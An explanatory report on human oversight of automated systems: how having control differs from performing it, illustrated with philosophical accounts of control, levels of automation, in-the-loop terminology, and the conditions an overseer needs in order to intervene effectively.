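# Having control versus performing control: awareness, ability and trust in the human oversight of automated systems

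## What is the difference between having control and performing it?

Human oversight means having a person watch an automated system and correct it when it goes wrong. An automated system here is a machine that does a job people used to do, such as an autopilot, a car's lane-keeping system, or software that recommends which benefit claims to pay. Most research on oversight comes from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), with contributions from philosophy, law and, lately, computer science. Much of the confusion in this research comes from the word "control", which can mean the activity of controlling something or the power to control it.

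A person can have control without performing it. The supervisor of a chemical plant may sit through a whole shift without touching anything, but she has control because she reads the displays, knows what the readings imply, and would notice and fix any valve that stuck. An office clerk who clicks "approve" on a computer's recommendations, one every minute or so, only performs control if he could not recognise a bad one. Nothing goes out without his click, but he would approve a bad recommendation like the rest.

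Performing control means acting on a system to change or hold its course, for example by steering, approving or stopping it. Having control means being able to bring about the outcome one wants across the situations that may arise, whether or not one is acting on the system now. (Philosophers speak of "exercising" and "possessing" control, and they dispute how far someone can possess control without exercising it.) Good results in one situation don't show that someone has control, because a clerk who approves every recommendation will do as well as anyone on a day when all the recommendations happen to be sound.

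The supervisor and the clerk are both overseers, people whose job is to watch an automated system and intervene when it fails, but only the supervisor could do that job. She has awareness, ability and well-founded trust, which the clerk lacks. Awareness is knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what is likely to come next. Ability is the practised skill to diagnose a fault and carry out the right correction in time. Her trust is well founded because she relies on the system about as far as its reliability warrants. She also needs the authority to overrule it and enough time to do so.

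Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, collect dictionary definitions of "control" in both senses, then settle on one that treats it as a power. They write that controlling a situation means having enough influence over it that it develops, or stays, in a way the controlling agent prefers. Because this influence has to pass a threshold, an agent may still have influence but no longer have control if other forces affect the situation too strongly. The agent also needs at least some capacity to perceive and to act, and more capacity to think as the situation grows more complex.

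Engineers and psychologists both use "control" to mean the activity of sensing changes in the environment and responding to them to reach a goal, as Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018) note in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*. A thermostat does this when it regulates a room's temperature. Problems arise when someone presents evidence of this activity, such as a log full of approvals, as proof that a person has the power to control the system.

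### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

The plant supervisor works under what engineers call supervisory control, in which the machine does the continuous work while a person sets its goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. In an early and influential treatment, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined how a human operator and a computer could divide the work of using remotely operated undersea vehicles to search for, recover and handle objects on the seabed. Human divers were near their depth limits, and an operator on the surface had to move a mechanical arm in cloudy water using a delayed, noisy signal. A computer could take over short stretches of the job.

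A manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, from the same years, illustrates this arrangement. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the arm to the nut, recorded the position and entered commands to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program went back to turn it again. Otherwise the nut was free, and a second program could drop it in a box. The operator only watched while the programs ran, but could pull on the control stick to return the arm to manual control or press a stop button to freeze it. The operator performed control at the start and perhaps not again, but had control for as long as the stick worked and they could see when the arm had slipped.

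Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where they work on it at different times. The choice is still open for cars, and de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) discuss it in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*. Under traded control, the driver delegates the driving, supervises it and occasionally takes it back, so for long stretches the driver's control is only the ability to take over.

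The 1978 report is best known for a scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything without help from the computer. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 10 it acts on its own and ignores the person.

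Such a scale ranks arrangements by how much authority the machine has. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, object that this makes the step from level 5 to level 6 look like one more increase in authority, when it is a change in kind. At level 5 nothing happens unless the person acts, whereas at level 6 the machine goes ahead unless the person objects.

A further limitation is that, even with the break marked, a level describes who acts, in what order and with whose permission, but not who could act well. A ten-second veto window is an opportunity, and whether the person at the desk could use it depends on whether she would notice the fault, know what to do and have enough time. Of the two opening cases, the clerk sits at level 5, while the supervisor, whose plant runs without her approval, sits at level 6 or higher. The scale therefore gives the odd result that the machine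 has more authority in the case where the person has more control.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, trace the weakness to the model behind such scales, a single cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, with a person either inside or outside it. The levels emphasize deciding and acting, but the failures that critics report, such as lost awareness and misplaced trust, arise largely in orienting, when a person makes sense of what she sees. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

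### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents and AI companies more often speak of a "human in the loop". The loop was originally a control loop, in which sensors report a machine's state, a controller compares it with the goal and sends an instruction, the machine's state changes, and the sensors report again. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, an article by a NASA researcher for air traffic controllers, explains the terms with everyday examples. Someone driving a manual car through city traffic is in the loop. Someone asleep while a coffee maker runs on its timer is out of the loop. Someone on the loop would supervise the coffee maker all night, knowing the sequence of states it goes through and staying ready to step in if one of them failed. Barshi calls this position tricky, and supervisory control puts people in it.

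The terms have conflicting definitions. Merat and colleagues, a working group of researchers and car makers from Europe, North America and Japan, define them for driving by whether the driver is physically controlling the car and whether the driver is monitoring. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. The group treats these three states as points along a continuum of engagement.

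Baum and Laux define the terms by cause and effect, without reference to attention. A person is in the loop if the process yields no decision without their contribution, and on the loop if decisions are made by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. The clerk is in the loop by this definition, since every decision needs his click, but out of it by the driving definition, since he monitors nothing. Both definitions are useful, but a reader who sees only the phrase "human in the loop" cannot tell whether it means that the person is attentive or merely necessary.

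Baum and Laux do not count the clerk as an overseer. They require an overseer to be systematically prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They also recognize the value of monitoring without intervening. When a person on the loop checks an output and lets it pass, the check makes no causal difference to that output, but the person would have stopped a defective one.

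One person can occupy several positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is a gate for the lane changes and a switch for the route. The braking happens too fast for the driver to approve or override, so the driver can influence it only beforehand, by adjusting its sensitivity.

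DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes this dependence on where one draws the boundaries of the process a main complaint in *The End of the Loop*. One example is a driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. If the process includes switching the system on and off, or steering, the driver is in the loop. If it covers only speed and distance, the same driver in the same car is on the loop. DiNapoli adds that the phrase sets no threshold for how much involvement counts, and that policymakers who use it are tempted to add a person at the end of a process while ignoring the human decisions made earlier. DiNapoli wants the US Department of Defense to drop the vocabulary and ask how, and to what extent, people retain control. Baum and Laux accept that their classification of gates and switches also depends on how one defines the process, but their question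 has a definite answer once that is settled.

Another objection is that "in the loop" has two meanings. In ordinary speech, keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping her informed, usually without expecting her to do anything. In a control loop, information travels one way and instructions travel back. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing*, a title modelled on "greenwashing", that talk of humans in loops confuses the two, so an organisation can show a person some output and offer the reassurance that would be justified only if she could steer the machine. They also say that decision software has no return path at all. That seems too strong, since a reviewer who can reject a recommendation does send something back, but being told about an outcome is still different from being able to change it. The clerk has the opposite problem, because he has a button that changes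 the outcome but lacks the understanding to use it.

### Separating oversight from control

Manheim and Homewood propose separate meanings for "control" and "oversight". In their scheme, the people and mechanisms that run a system exercise control before or during its operation to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the fact or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against repeating them. They draw on work about company boards, which defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as monitoring what others do without doing it oneself.

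A fuel-injector pump works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by building in limits. An auditor who reads last month's logs is exercising oversight but cannot undo the events they record. Control and oversight also depend on each other. An alarm that flags anomalies prevents nothing unless someone can then act on the system, so Manheim and Homewood argue that preventive oversight requires control.

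The proposal usefully makes an organisation state which of the two it is offering, but it does not remove the boundary problem. Manheim and Homewood describe a production line with a human inspector at the end, which can be seen as either an automated line plus an overseer or a single system with a person in the loop. They treat the choice as a management decision that should be clearly documented.

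Their usage also differs from the common one. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) reports that human oversight is broadly understood as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence the system. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the European Union's AI Act goes further and expects overseers to be able to interpret, override, reverse or disregard a system's outputs. Manheim and Homewood class whatever part of that happens in real time as control.

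More important, a division by timing and level of management does not separate the supervisor from the clerk, because both work in real time and inside the operation. Manheim and Homewood separately warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined result, like the clerk, gives an automated process only the appearance of human oversight. The clerk is disqualified because he lacks the capacity that their borrowed definition of control requires.

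### Fewer occasions to act, the same responsibility

In a fully manual car nobody needs these distinctions, because a driver who steers well demonstrates her ability by doing so. Automation removes most occasions to perform control but leaves people answerable for the result. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that turning active controllers into passive monitors can be a problematic design choice, especially when society still holds the monitor responsible for what the system does.

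Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a shift to humans on the loop. One wanted the energy industry to release the human from the loop step by step as confidence in the system grew. DiNapoli quotes General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who told a US Senate committee in 2020 that some systems had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to make decisions fast enough. By 2024, Craig Martell, then the Defense Department's chief AI officer, doubted that it was still possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

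Requiring a person to approve each decision does not guarantee real control either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this the strongest but slowest form of human control, and notes that it turns into rubber-stamping when there are many decisions to approve. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, now prompt users for such approvals as they work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* observes that this blurs the line between user and overseer, because someone who only wanted a task done becomes responsible for checking it.

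The law can reward organisations for performing control they don't have. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux point out that a perfunctory human check can satisfy that wording. Article 14 of the AI Act asks instead for effective oversight, so a well-prepared person who monitors the system (on the loop) may protect the public better than a clerk who approves each decision (in the loop). If nobody checks that the person is prepared, an organisation can end up with the manager described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, who is responsible for a system but can neither understand nor change it.

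## Can someone who never intervenes still be in control?

The plant supervisor who touches nothing all shift resembles the driver in a well-known example from *The Problem of Action* (1978), by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. The driver's car coasts downhill under gravity alone, and the driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and never adjusts either. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver was "prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so "more or less effectively".

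Frankfurt wanted to know what separates what people do from what merely happens to them, such as digestion. The leading answer at the time was Donald Davidson's causal theory, on which a movement is an action if the person's reasons caused it. Davidson himself described a problem case for this theory, in which a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens and the man falls. His desire caused the movement, yet he did not drop the man intentionally. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, argues that the case troubles us because the climber has no control over his hand when it opens. Frankfurt's solution was to ask whether the person could correct a movement while it is under way.

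### The capacity view

Several later philosophers built on the example of the coasting driver. Hendrickx (2023), in *Agentially Controlled Action*, calls their positions "mere capacity views" because they hold that being able to intervene in a movement is enough to control it. Di Nucci defends this view by arguing that if control were always something a person does, using it to explain what it is to do something would be circular, so some form of control must not itself be an activity.

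The philosophers in this group disagree about what the person must be able to do. Frankfurt requires the ability to compensate when something threatens to push the movement off course, and Jing Zhu traces that ability to underlying structures that let a person guide her body. Helen Steward goes further and requires that the person could at any instant prevent, halt, reverse or change the movement. A dancer who could do this controls her steps even if she isn't consciously supervising each one. Yair Levy requires both the capacity and the opportunity, at that moment, to stop the movement or continue it intentionally. For an action to be intentional, Di Nucci adds a condition about knowledge. Someone who calls back an unfamiliar number and reaches a friend has not intentionally called that friend if nobody could have expected her to know that the number was his.

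These philosophers wrote mostly about how people control their own bodily movements, but their disagreements matter for machines too. A worker with only an emergency stop button can halt a conveyor belt, which roughly meets Levy's condition. Stopping is also the right correction for most conveyor belt faults. It is rarely right for an aircraft in flight, and a pilot who could only switch the engines off would fail Frankfurt's test. Because Levy's condition requires "opportunity", it excludes an operator who has the skill to intervene but is locked out of the controls. Di Nucci's condition suggests also excluding an operator who has working controls but could not be expected to find out what the machine is doing.

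Alfred Mele, a defender of causal theories, objected that the coasting driver can be satisfied with the car's course only if he has some desire or intention about it, and that it is natural to say he coasts because he wants to. Di Nucci replies that the driver may have such an intention but doesn't need one. The driver may simply intend to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting doesn't prevent that. Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions, which suggests that people often fail to act because they never formed an intention to act.

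Mele seems right that the driver needs some standard to judge the car by, since without one he could not tell when to brake, though Di Nucci also seems right that he does not have to decide, minute by minute, to let the car roll on. If the same is true of the plant supervisor, she must know what a well-running plant looks like but does not have to keep approving how it runs, and the lack of approvals in her log is no evidence that she lacks control.

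### Control as a success rate

Frankfurt's "more or less effectively" leaves open how effective an intervention has to be. *The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd, 2021) offers a way to measure this. On Shepherd's account, a person exercises control by bringing their behaviour into line with a plan, by a route that normally leads to success. The plan can be any mental state that sets a goal and moves the person towards it. A person possesses control when they are in a position to carry out the plan repeatedly, even when circumstances get in the way.

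Shepherd explains the difference with the example of Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who has never hit a home run. One day Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. The result matches his plan perfectly. To find out how much control he had, Shepherd keeps the intention fixed and varies everything else a little. The ball might arrive one mile per hour faster or an inch lower, or Frankie's muscles might be slightly more tired. The proportion of these variations in which he would still hit a home run measures his control, and it is close to zero.

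A person's degree of control depends on what counts as success. Shepherd imagines a darts player who throws at the bullseye a hundred times. He hits it 11 times, lands within one inch of it 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his degree of control is 0.11, 0.46 or 0.82 by those three standards.

Control also depends on the set of circumstances considered, which Shepherd says must be "well selected". The set should be large enough that adding more cases would hardly change the result, and whoever selects it should state what varies and what stays fixed. An amateur darts player may throw well only in his own pub with his own darts, while a professional throws well in any pub with most brands of darts. Shepherd declines to give a single figure for a person's control over all circumstances, because averaging would hide why the person does well in some conditions and badly in others.

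Frankfurt's driver fits this account easily. Shepherd holds that someone who intentionally refrains from doing something may possess control over the events concerned without exercising it. The driver who leaves the brake alone possesses control if he would brake successfully in most of the situations that call for it, regardless of how often he has braked on this hill.

### Two overseers with the same record

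Suppose that Ruth and Karl oversee similar automated plants, and each has worked 1,000 hours without a fault. Suppose also that, of ten plausible kinds of fault, Ruth would correct nine in time and Karl only two. On the capacity view, Ruth had more control all along, including when neither of them was doing anything.

That verdict depends on which circumstances count. If the count covers only the 1,000 uneventful hours, both overseers succeed every time, as would someone asleep at the desk. If it covers 10,000 hours in which each of the ten faults occurs once, Ruth's plant runs properly in all but one hour and Karl's in all but eight, so their success rates are 99.99 and 99.92 per cent. The difference is tiny because the machine ran properly without help nearly all the time. A measure of what the overseers can do must therefore count only the occasions when the machine needs intervention.

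The weighting of the faults can reverse the ranking. Suppose that two of the ten kinds are common, each making up 40 per cent of the faults that occur, while the other eight make up 2.5 per cent each. Karl can correct only the two common kinds, and Ruth can correct everything except one of the common kinds. If the kinds are weighted by frequency, Karl corrects 80 per cent of faults and Ruth 60. But suppose each rare fault does ten times as much harm as a common one. Out of every 100 faults, the 80 common ones would then do 80 units of harm and the 20 rare ones 200. Ruth would prevent 240 of these 280 units and Karl 80.

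| What counts | Ruth | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 uneventful hours | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 hours containing ten faults | 99.99% | 99.92% |
| The ten kinds of fault, counted equally | 90% | 20% |
| Faults weighted by frequency | 60% | 80% |
| Faults weighted by frequency and harm | 86% | 29% |

In general, if faults of kind *i* have weight *w*ᵢ and the overseer would correct them with probability *p*ᵢ, her control is the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ divided by the sum of the weights. Shepherd allows probabilities to be attached to the circumstances, which covers weighting by frequency. Weighting by harm goes beyond this, but a similar issue arises in a puzzle about fragility that Shepherd takes from the philosophers Manley and Wasserman. One object is too strong for any human to break but snaps easily in a giant's hands. Another breaks under light pressure, which giants are too clumsy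 to apply. Humans would call the second object fragile and giants the first, and Shepherd finds it reasonable to say that neither is more fragile in absolute terms.

If an overseer's job is to prevent disasters, the employer should go by the last row of the table and hire Ruth. If a separate safety system already catches the rare faults, the employer can leave them out of the comparison, and Karl is the better choice. An organisation that claims to have a person in control should therefore say which faults it has in mind and how it weighs them, although even a good list will leave out any faults that nobody thought of.

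A less obvious problem is that Shepherd's measure assumes the agent is acting on the plan in every circumstance in the set. Frankie always intends to hit a home run, and the darts player always aims at the board, but an overseer in her nine-hundredth quiet hour may no longer be trying to find faults. If the figure of nine in ten describes what Ruth would do just after being warned of a test, it overstates her control on an ordinary night. Shepherd allows for this by letting motivation and distraction vary across circumstances, which seems essential when measuring an overseer's control.

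### The objection from breathing

Hendrickx thinks the capacity view is mistaken from the start, and uses breathing to argue this. In ordinary breathing, sensors in the brainstem and near the heart monitor the blood, mainly for carbon dioxide. Centres in the brainstem then adjust the rhythm and depth of the breath through the diaphragm and the muscles of the ribs and abdomen. A person can also breathe actively, for instance to make a dramatic pause in a speech, which uses the motor cortex, a brain area involved in voluntary movement. If ordinary breathing doesn't supply enough oxygen, the person feels out of breath and takes over by breathing more deeply.

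Ordinary breathing matches Frankfurt's description of the driver, since the process runs by itself and the person is ready to correct it if it goes wrong. The capacity view therefore seems to imply that ordinary breathing is something we do, and that a person who would wake and gasp if her breathing failed is acting while asleep. Yet even defenders of the capacity view treat ordinary breathing as a standard example of mere behaviour.

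Di Nucci and Levy have replied that our power over such processes is limited. Nobody can hold her breath indefinitely, because a reflex eventually takes over. Hendrickx answers with the examples of swallowing and posture. Patients with a fear of swallowing avoid it for long stretches, and a determined person could presumably manage her posture deliberately for the rest of her life. One could also reply that control requires awareness of one's ability to intervene. If that means having the ability in mind, the requirement is too strict, since drivers change gear without thinking about how they would recover from a slip. If it means only that the person could call the ability to mind, ordinary breathing would again count as controlled.

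Hendrickx prefers a causal view, on which a person controls a movement only while she is influencing it, though the influence can be very small. Wayne Wu and Denis Buehler have argued that directing attention is a way of exerting control, and Chandra Sripada finds control in decisions that take a few hundred milliseconds. On this view the coasting driver is in control because she is watching the road and repeatedly deciding to leave the car alone. If her thoughts drifted to an argument at work, she would stop being in control, even with her hands an inch from the wheel.

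The breathing case shows most clearly that being able to override a process does not make the process one's own action, but an overseer can control a machine without claiming its actions as her own. The plant's regulators hold the pressure steady much as the brainstem keeps a person breathing, and nobody would say the supervisor holds it steady herself. Oversight depends on whether she would successfully take over if the regulators failed. By that standard, a person has rather good control over her breathing, since she gets a warning that is hard to ignore and has known since early childhood how to respond.

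Hendrickx means the argument to count against control as well as action, and it has some force when the mind wanders. A daydreaming driver still knows how to brake, but she may notice the bend too late. A defender of the capacity view can accept this, because someone who would not notice a fault in time is unable to correct it. The causal and capacity views disagree only when something else does the noticing, as in a car that reliably alerts its driver a minute before she is needed. The causal view implies that she controls nothing while she daydreams, whereas the capacity view implies that she has control the whole time, provided that a minute is enough for her. The capacity view's answer suits oversight better, because the car would end up where she wants it. Without such an alarm, though, her control depends on her attention, so an overseer who never intervenes must still keep watching.

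### Steering without an alternative

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, describes the reverse of having control without performing it, a driver who controls her car without having control over it. She steers to the right in the normal way. She doesn't know that the steering is faulty and that if she tried to turn in any other direction, the car would veer to the right exactly as it does now. She never tries, so the fault has no effect. Fischer says that she has "guidance control", because she actually guides the car, but lacks "regulative control", the power to guide it somewhere else.

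Fischer's terms are easy to confuse with Frankfurt's, because Frankfurt uses "guidance" to mean a readiness to change the car's course. Frankfurt's driver could steer the car elsewhere even while doing nothing. Fischer's driver does steer, but the car could not go anywhere else, so in this report's vocabulary the driver performs control without having it.

Fischer, who developed this account with Mark Ravizza, wanted to show that people can be morally responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise. On this account, responsibility requires guidance control, which means that the action comes from the person's own way of deciding and that this way of deciding is "moderately reasons-responsive". To test this, one keeps the way of deciding fixed and asks whether there is some situation in which the person would have a reason to act differently and would act on it. She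 must also recognize reasons in a reasonably coherent pattern. Guidance control of consequences in the outside world also requires that a different bodily movement would have led to a different result. When Fischer tests for this, he keeps the actual process fixed and leaves out anything that did not happen. The hidden fault did not affect the turn, so it is left out and the driver passes this test.

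The same account covers failures to act. A man on a beach sees a child drowning and decides not to help because he is lazy. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer holds him responsible for not trying, but not for the fact that the child wasn't saved, because nothing he could have done with his body would have changed that. An overseer whose stop button is disconnected without her knowledge is in a similar position. If she idly watches an accident unfold, we can blame her for not pressing the button, but hardly for the accident.

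### Tracking and tracing

Fischer and Ravizza's work reached engineering through the debate on autonomous weapons, where the phrase "meaningful human control" first became widely used. Participants worried that a machine might do something terrible for which nobody could properly be held responsible. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted guidance control to address this worry, and *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) sets out the two resulting conditions.

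The tracking condition is that the whole system, people and machine together, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to the mercury in a thermometer, which tracks temperature because it rises and falls with it, but does not track humidity. The tracing condition is that one can trace the system's behaviour, abilities and possible effects back to at least one person who properly understands the system, both morally and technically. That person may be a user or a designer.

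Neither condition requires an operator who is ready to intervene. A modern passenger lift has no attendant, but its doors reopen when they touch an arm, and it will not move while they are open. It responds to people's reasons for avoiding injury, and its engineers understand how. It plausibly meets both conditions although nobody is watching it. The engineers performed their control years ago, when they designed the lift. Fear of machines taking control can obscure the possibility of having control without intervening. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) points out that people often introduce new technology to gain more control over a task.

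Conversely, someone can be able to intervene and still lack control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a hiring system that scores video interviews by correlating candidates' facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice with traits such as creativity. The employer sets the pass mark and could presumably ignore the scores, but nobody explains to the employer how the system arrived at them. If it were tracking accent instead of creativity, the employer couldn't tell, so the power to overrule it would be of little use.

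### Must someone be able to stop it?

Those who insist on an operator can reply that tracking and tracing concern responsibility rather than safety, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based them on a theory of responsibility. Fischer's faulty car shows that responsibility does not guarantee safety. The driver is fully responsible for turning right, but she could not steer away if a child ran out on that side of the road. A passenger who knew about the fault would not be reassured to hear that the car was under guidance control.

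Driving law has long required the ability to control a vehicle. Flemisch and colleagues quote the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which demands that every driver shall "at all times be able to control his vehicle". Frankfurt's coasting driver therefore complies, while Fischer's driver does not. Flemisch and colleagues also discuss the throwing spears of Schöningen in Germany, which are about 300,000 years old, as an early case of a tool that can get out of control. After releasing a spear, the thrower can no longer influence its flight enough to matter. A rider can still influence a horse through the reins, even though a horse is far less predictable than a spear.

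A designer whose system runs without an operator is like the thrower, because the outcome depends entirely on an aim taken with certain circumstances in mind. That is good enough for a lift, which meets the same few situations every day. But Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues themselves observe that systems that learn, and that work among people in an open world, cannot be predicted precisely over time, and that their bad effects may show up only in hindsight. Nobody can establish in advance that such a system will respond to the right reasons in every situation it meets, so a person who can stop it is a safeguard in case it doesn't.

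One can also make this point using the tracking condition itself. The human reasons that matter include any reason someone acquires mid-run for wanting the machine to stop. If the machine has no way of receiving that reason, it fails to track it. A defender of tracking could answer that the machine might detect the danger for itself, as the lift does, but it might not do so in a situation its designers never imagined.

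The reply is persuasive for open-ended systems, but it does not show that a human operator is always the right safeguard. Flemisch and colleagues note that stock-trading programs act faster than any human can, so, as with the fuel-injector pump, people can control them only through limits they build in beforehand. Where there is time for a person to intervene, her presence helps only if she is able to do so. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to control the system. This match can easily fail, as in their example of a car that can complete whole trips by itself but whose driver must stay alert throughout and take over when an alarm sounds. The car does not monitor whether the driver is fit to do so.

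## Which conditions must hold before a person can intervene?

To intervene when the alarm sounds in a self-driving car, the driver has to hear it, see the danger, know which way to steer and be willing to overrule the car. The steering wheel has to work, and the driver has to act before the car reaches the danger. Several groups of researchers from different fields have listed what an overseer needs in order to intervene. Their lists overlap a good deal, although they use different words.

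### Four lists of conditions

*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish, sets out six dimensions of human control that Boardman and Butcher had earlier described for a NATO research team. All six are matters of degree. Three concern what the person can do. She should be free to choose among the possible courses of action, have some way to change the system's behaviour, and have enough time to decide and make the change. The other three concern what she knows. She should understand the situation, understand the system's state and the reasons for its recommendations, and be able to predict how it will behave in different circumstances.

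A shorter list comes from Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They reason backwards from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and conclude that an effective overseer needs four things:

- causal power, meaning that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects
- epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, including which action would help
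- self-control, meaning that she can decide on any of the available actions and follow through
- fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risks

How much causal power an overseer needs depends on the job. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone checking software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem. The first has no causal power if the button is broken, nor does the second if the university ignores her objections by default. An overseer lacks self-control if she is drunk or exhausted, or if her task, such as watching a fleet of driverless vehicles, is so dull that no normal person could stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues add the condition about intentions because a racist overseer of university admissions might meet the first three conditions and use her power to push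 down applicants of colour whom the software had ranked highly.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, provided that the goals would not come about anyway. Someone who wants the sun to rise, for example, does not control the sunrise. The definition is meant to fit companies and governments as well as individuals. Any of these controllers must be able to set and revise goals, and must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They also need "requisite variety", the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby's term for having enough capacity to counter whatever disturbs the system. A heating system can keep an office at 20°C only if it can supply heat as fast as the building loses it in the coldest week. The goals of the parts must also serve the goal of the whole,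 so a delivery company depends on drivers who are trying to arrive on time.

Chin and colleagues describe being in control as an active state. But they also say that people achieve goals through a system that can include machines, so a plant supervisor who touches nothing all shift can still be in control.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates the overseer's capability from the feasibility of the intervention. Capability covers the overseer's authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with any other overseers. Feasibility depends on whether an intervention is available, whether it addresses the risk, how much effort and money it requires, and how much delay it causes. One of the paper's examples is software that checks head scans for bleeding. A radiologist can correct a wrong report for one patient, and if the errors form a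 pattern, a clinical lead can suspend the software for the patients affected. Suspension is more feasible the better the hospital can cope without the software.

This distinction reveals a gap in the other lists. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so an overseer who could halt a whole production line has causal power even if halting it would be ruinous. They are right that she can stop the line, but if every stop loses a day's output, she will tend to wait until she is certain, and by then it may be too late. A less disruptive intervention, such as slowing the line for ten minutes, could give her more control without making her any more capable.

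The table sets the four lists against awareness, ability and trust, and then against four conditions that these three leave out.

| Condition | Boardman and McNeish | Sterz and colleagues | Chin and colleagues | Gaube and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | understanding of situation and system, prediction | epistemic access | sensing | situation awareness |
| Ability | not separate | epistemic access, self-control | decision-making, variety | skill |
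| Trust | not listed | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| Authority | freedom of choice | causal power | not listed | authority |
| Time | time to decide and act | causal power, epistemic access | variety | feasibility |
| Working means | ability to change the system's behaviour | causal power | intervention, variety | feasibility |
| Willingness | not listed | fitting intentions | aligned goals | willingness |

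Awareness appears in every list. Ability appears less often, partly because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out. They reason that a competent person is one who knows what to do and can do it, which their other conditions already cover. For practical purposes, ability still deserves its own row, because an organisation has to restore a lost skill through practice, not better displays.

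None of the lists includes trust as a condition. Sterz and colleagues say that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it, weakens epistemic access, self-control and intentions. Trust likewise seems to affect intervention through the other conditions, because an overseer who trusts the machine too much stops looking for faults, and one who trusts it too little overrules it when it is right.

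### Authority, time, means and willingness

Flemisch and colleagues relate control to ability, authority and responsibility. An organisation should match each person's responsibility to their ability and authority, and give nobody more authority than they have the ability to use. A night-shift overseer who will take the blame for an accident, but must telephone a manager before halting the plant, has too much responsibility for her authority. Allowing her to halt the plant herself solves this problem only if she also has the skill to use that authority.

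Formal permission to intervene may not be enough, because the organisation can discourage people from using it. Sterz and colleagues point out that if overseers must write a report every time they override the software, some will accept an output when rejecting it would be hard to explain. Having to explain a decision can also make people more attentive, but the problem here is that only overrides require an explanation. Asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals as well would keep this benefit without making approval the easier choice.

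Inagaki and Sheridan argue that whether a human should have final authority over automation depends on the context, although people often say a human must always have it. Their reasons are that human capabilities are limited and that authority is linked to responsibility. If a driver needs a second to react but has only half a second to avoid a crash, her authority to brake is useless, and a car that waits for her will hit the obstacle.

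Every part of an intervention uses some of the limited time available. Suppose a fault will cause damage after 30 seconds, and an overseer needs 10 seconds to notice it, 15 to work out the cause and 10 to correct it. She will be 5 seconds late even if she makes no mistakes. She would be in time if an alarm let her notice the fault within 2 seconds, or if the correction took 4 seconds instead of 10.

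An overseer who has the authority to intervene must also be willing to do so. Even well-meaning people may be unwilling when their job gives them conflicting goals. Sterz and colleagues imagine a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only remedy is to invite candidates whom the software rates lower, doing one part of the job looks like failing at the other. Gaube and colleagues describe a more common conflict, in which productivity targets reward people for accepting a machine's outputs quickly. Chin and colleagues would call both cases a misalignment of goals. The remedy is to change the job, since the people in both cases already have good intentions.

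### The chain of an intervention

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors a system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes. For a single fault, one can treat this loop as a chain of four steps: the overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to act, and act effectively in time.

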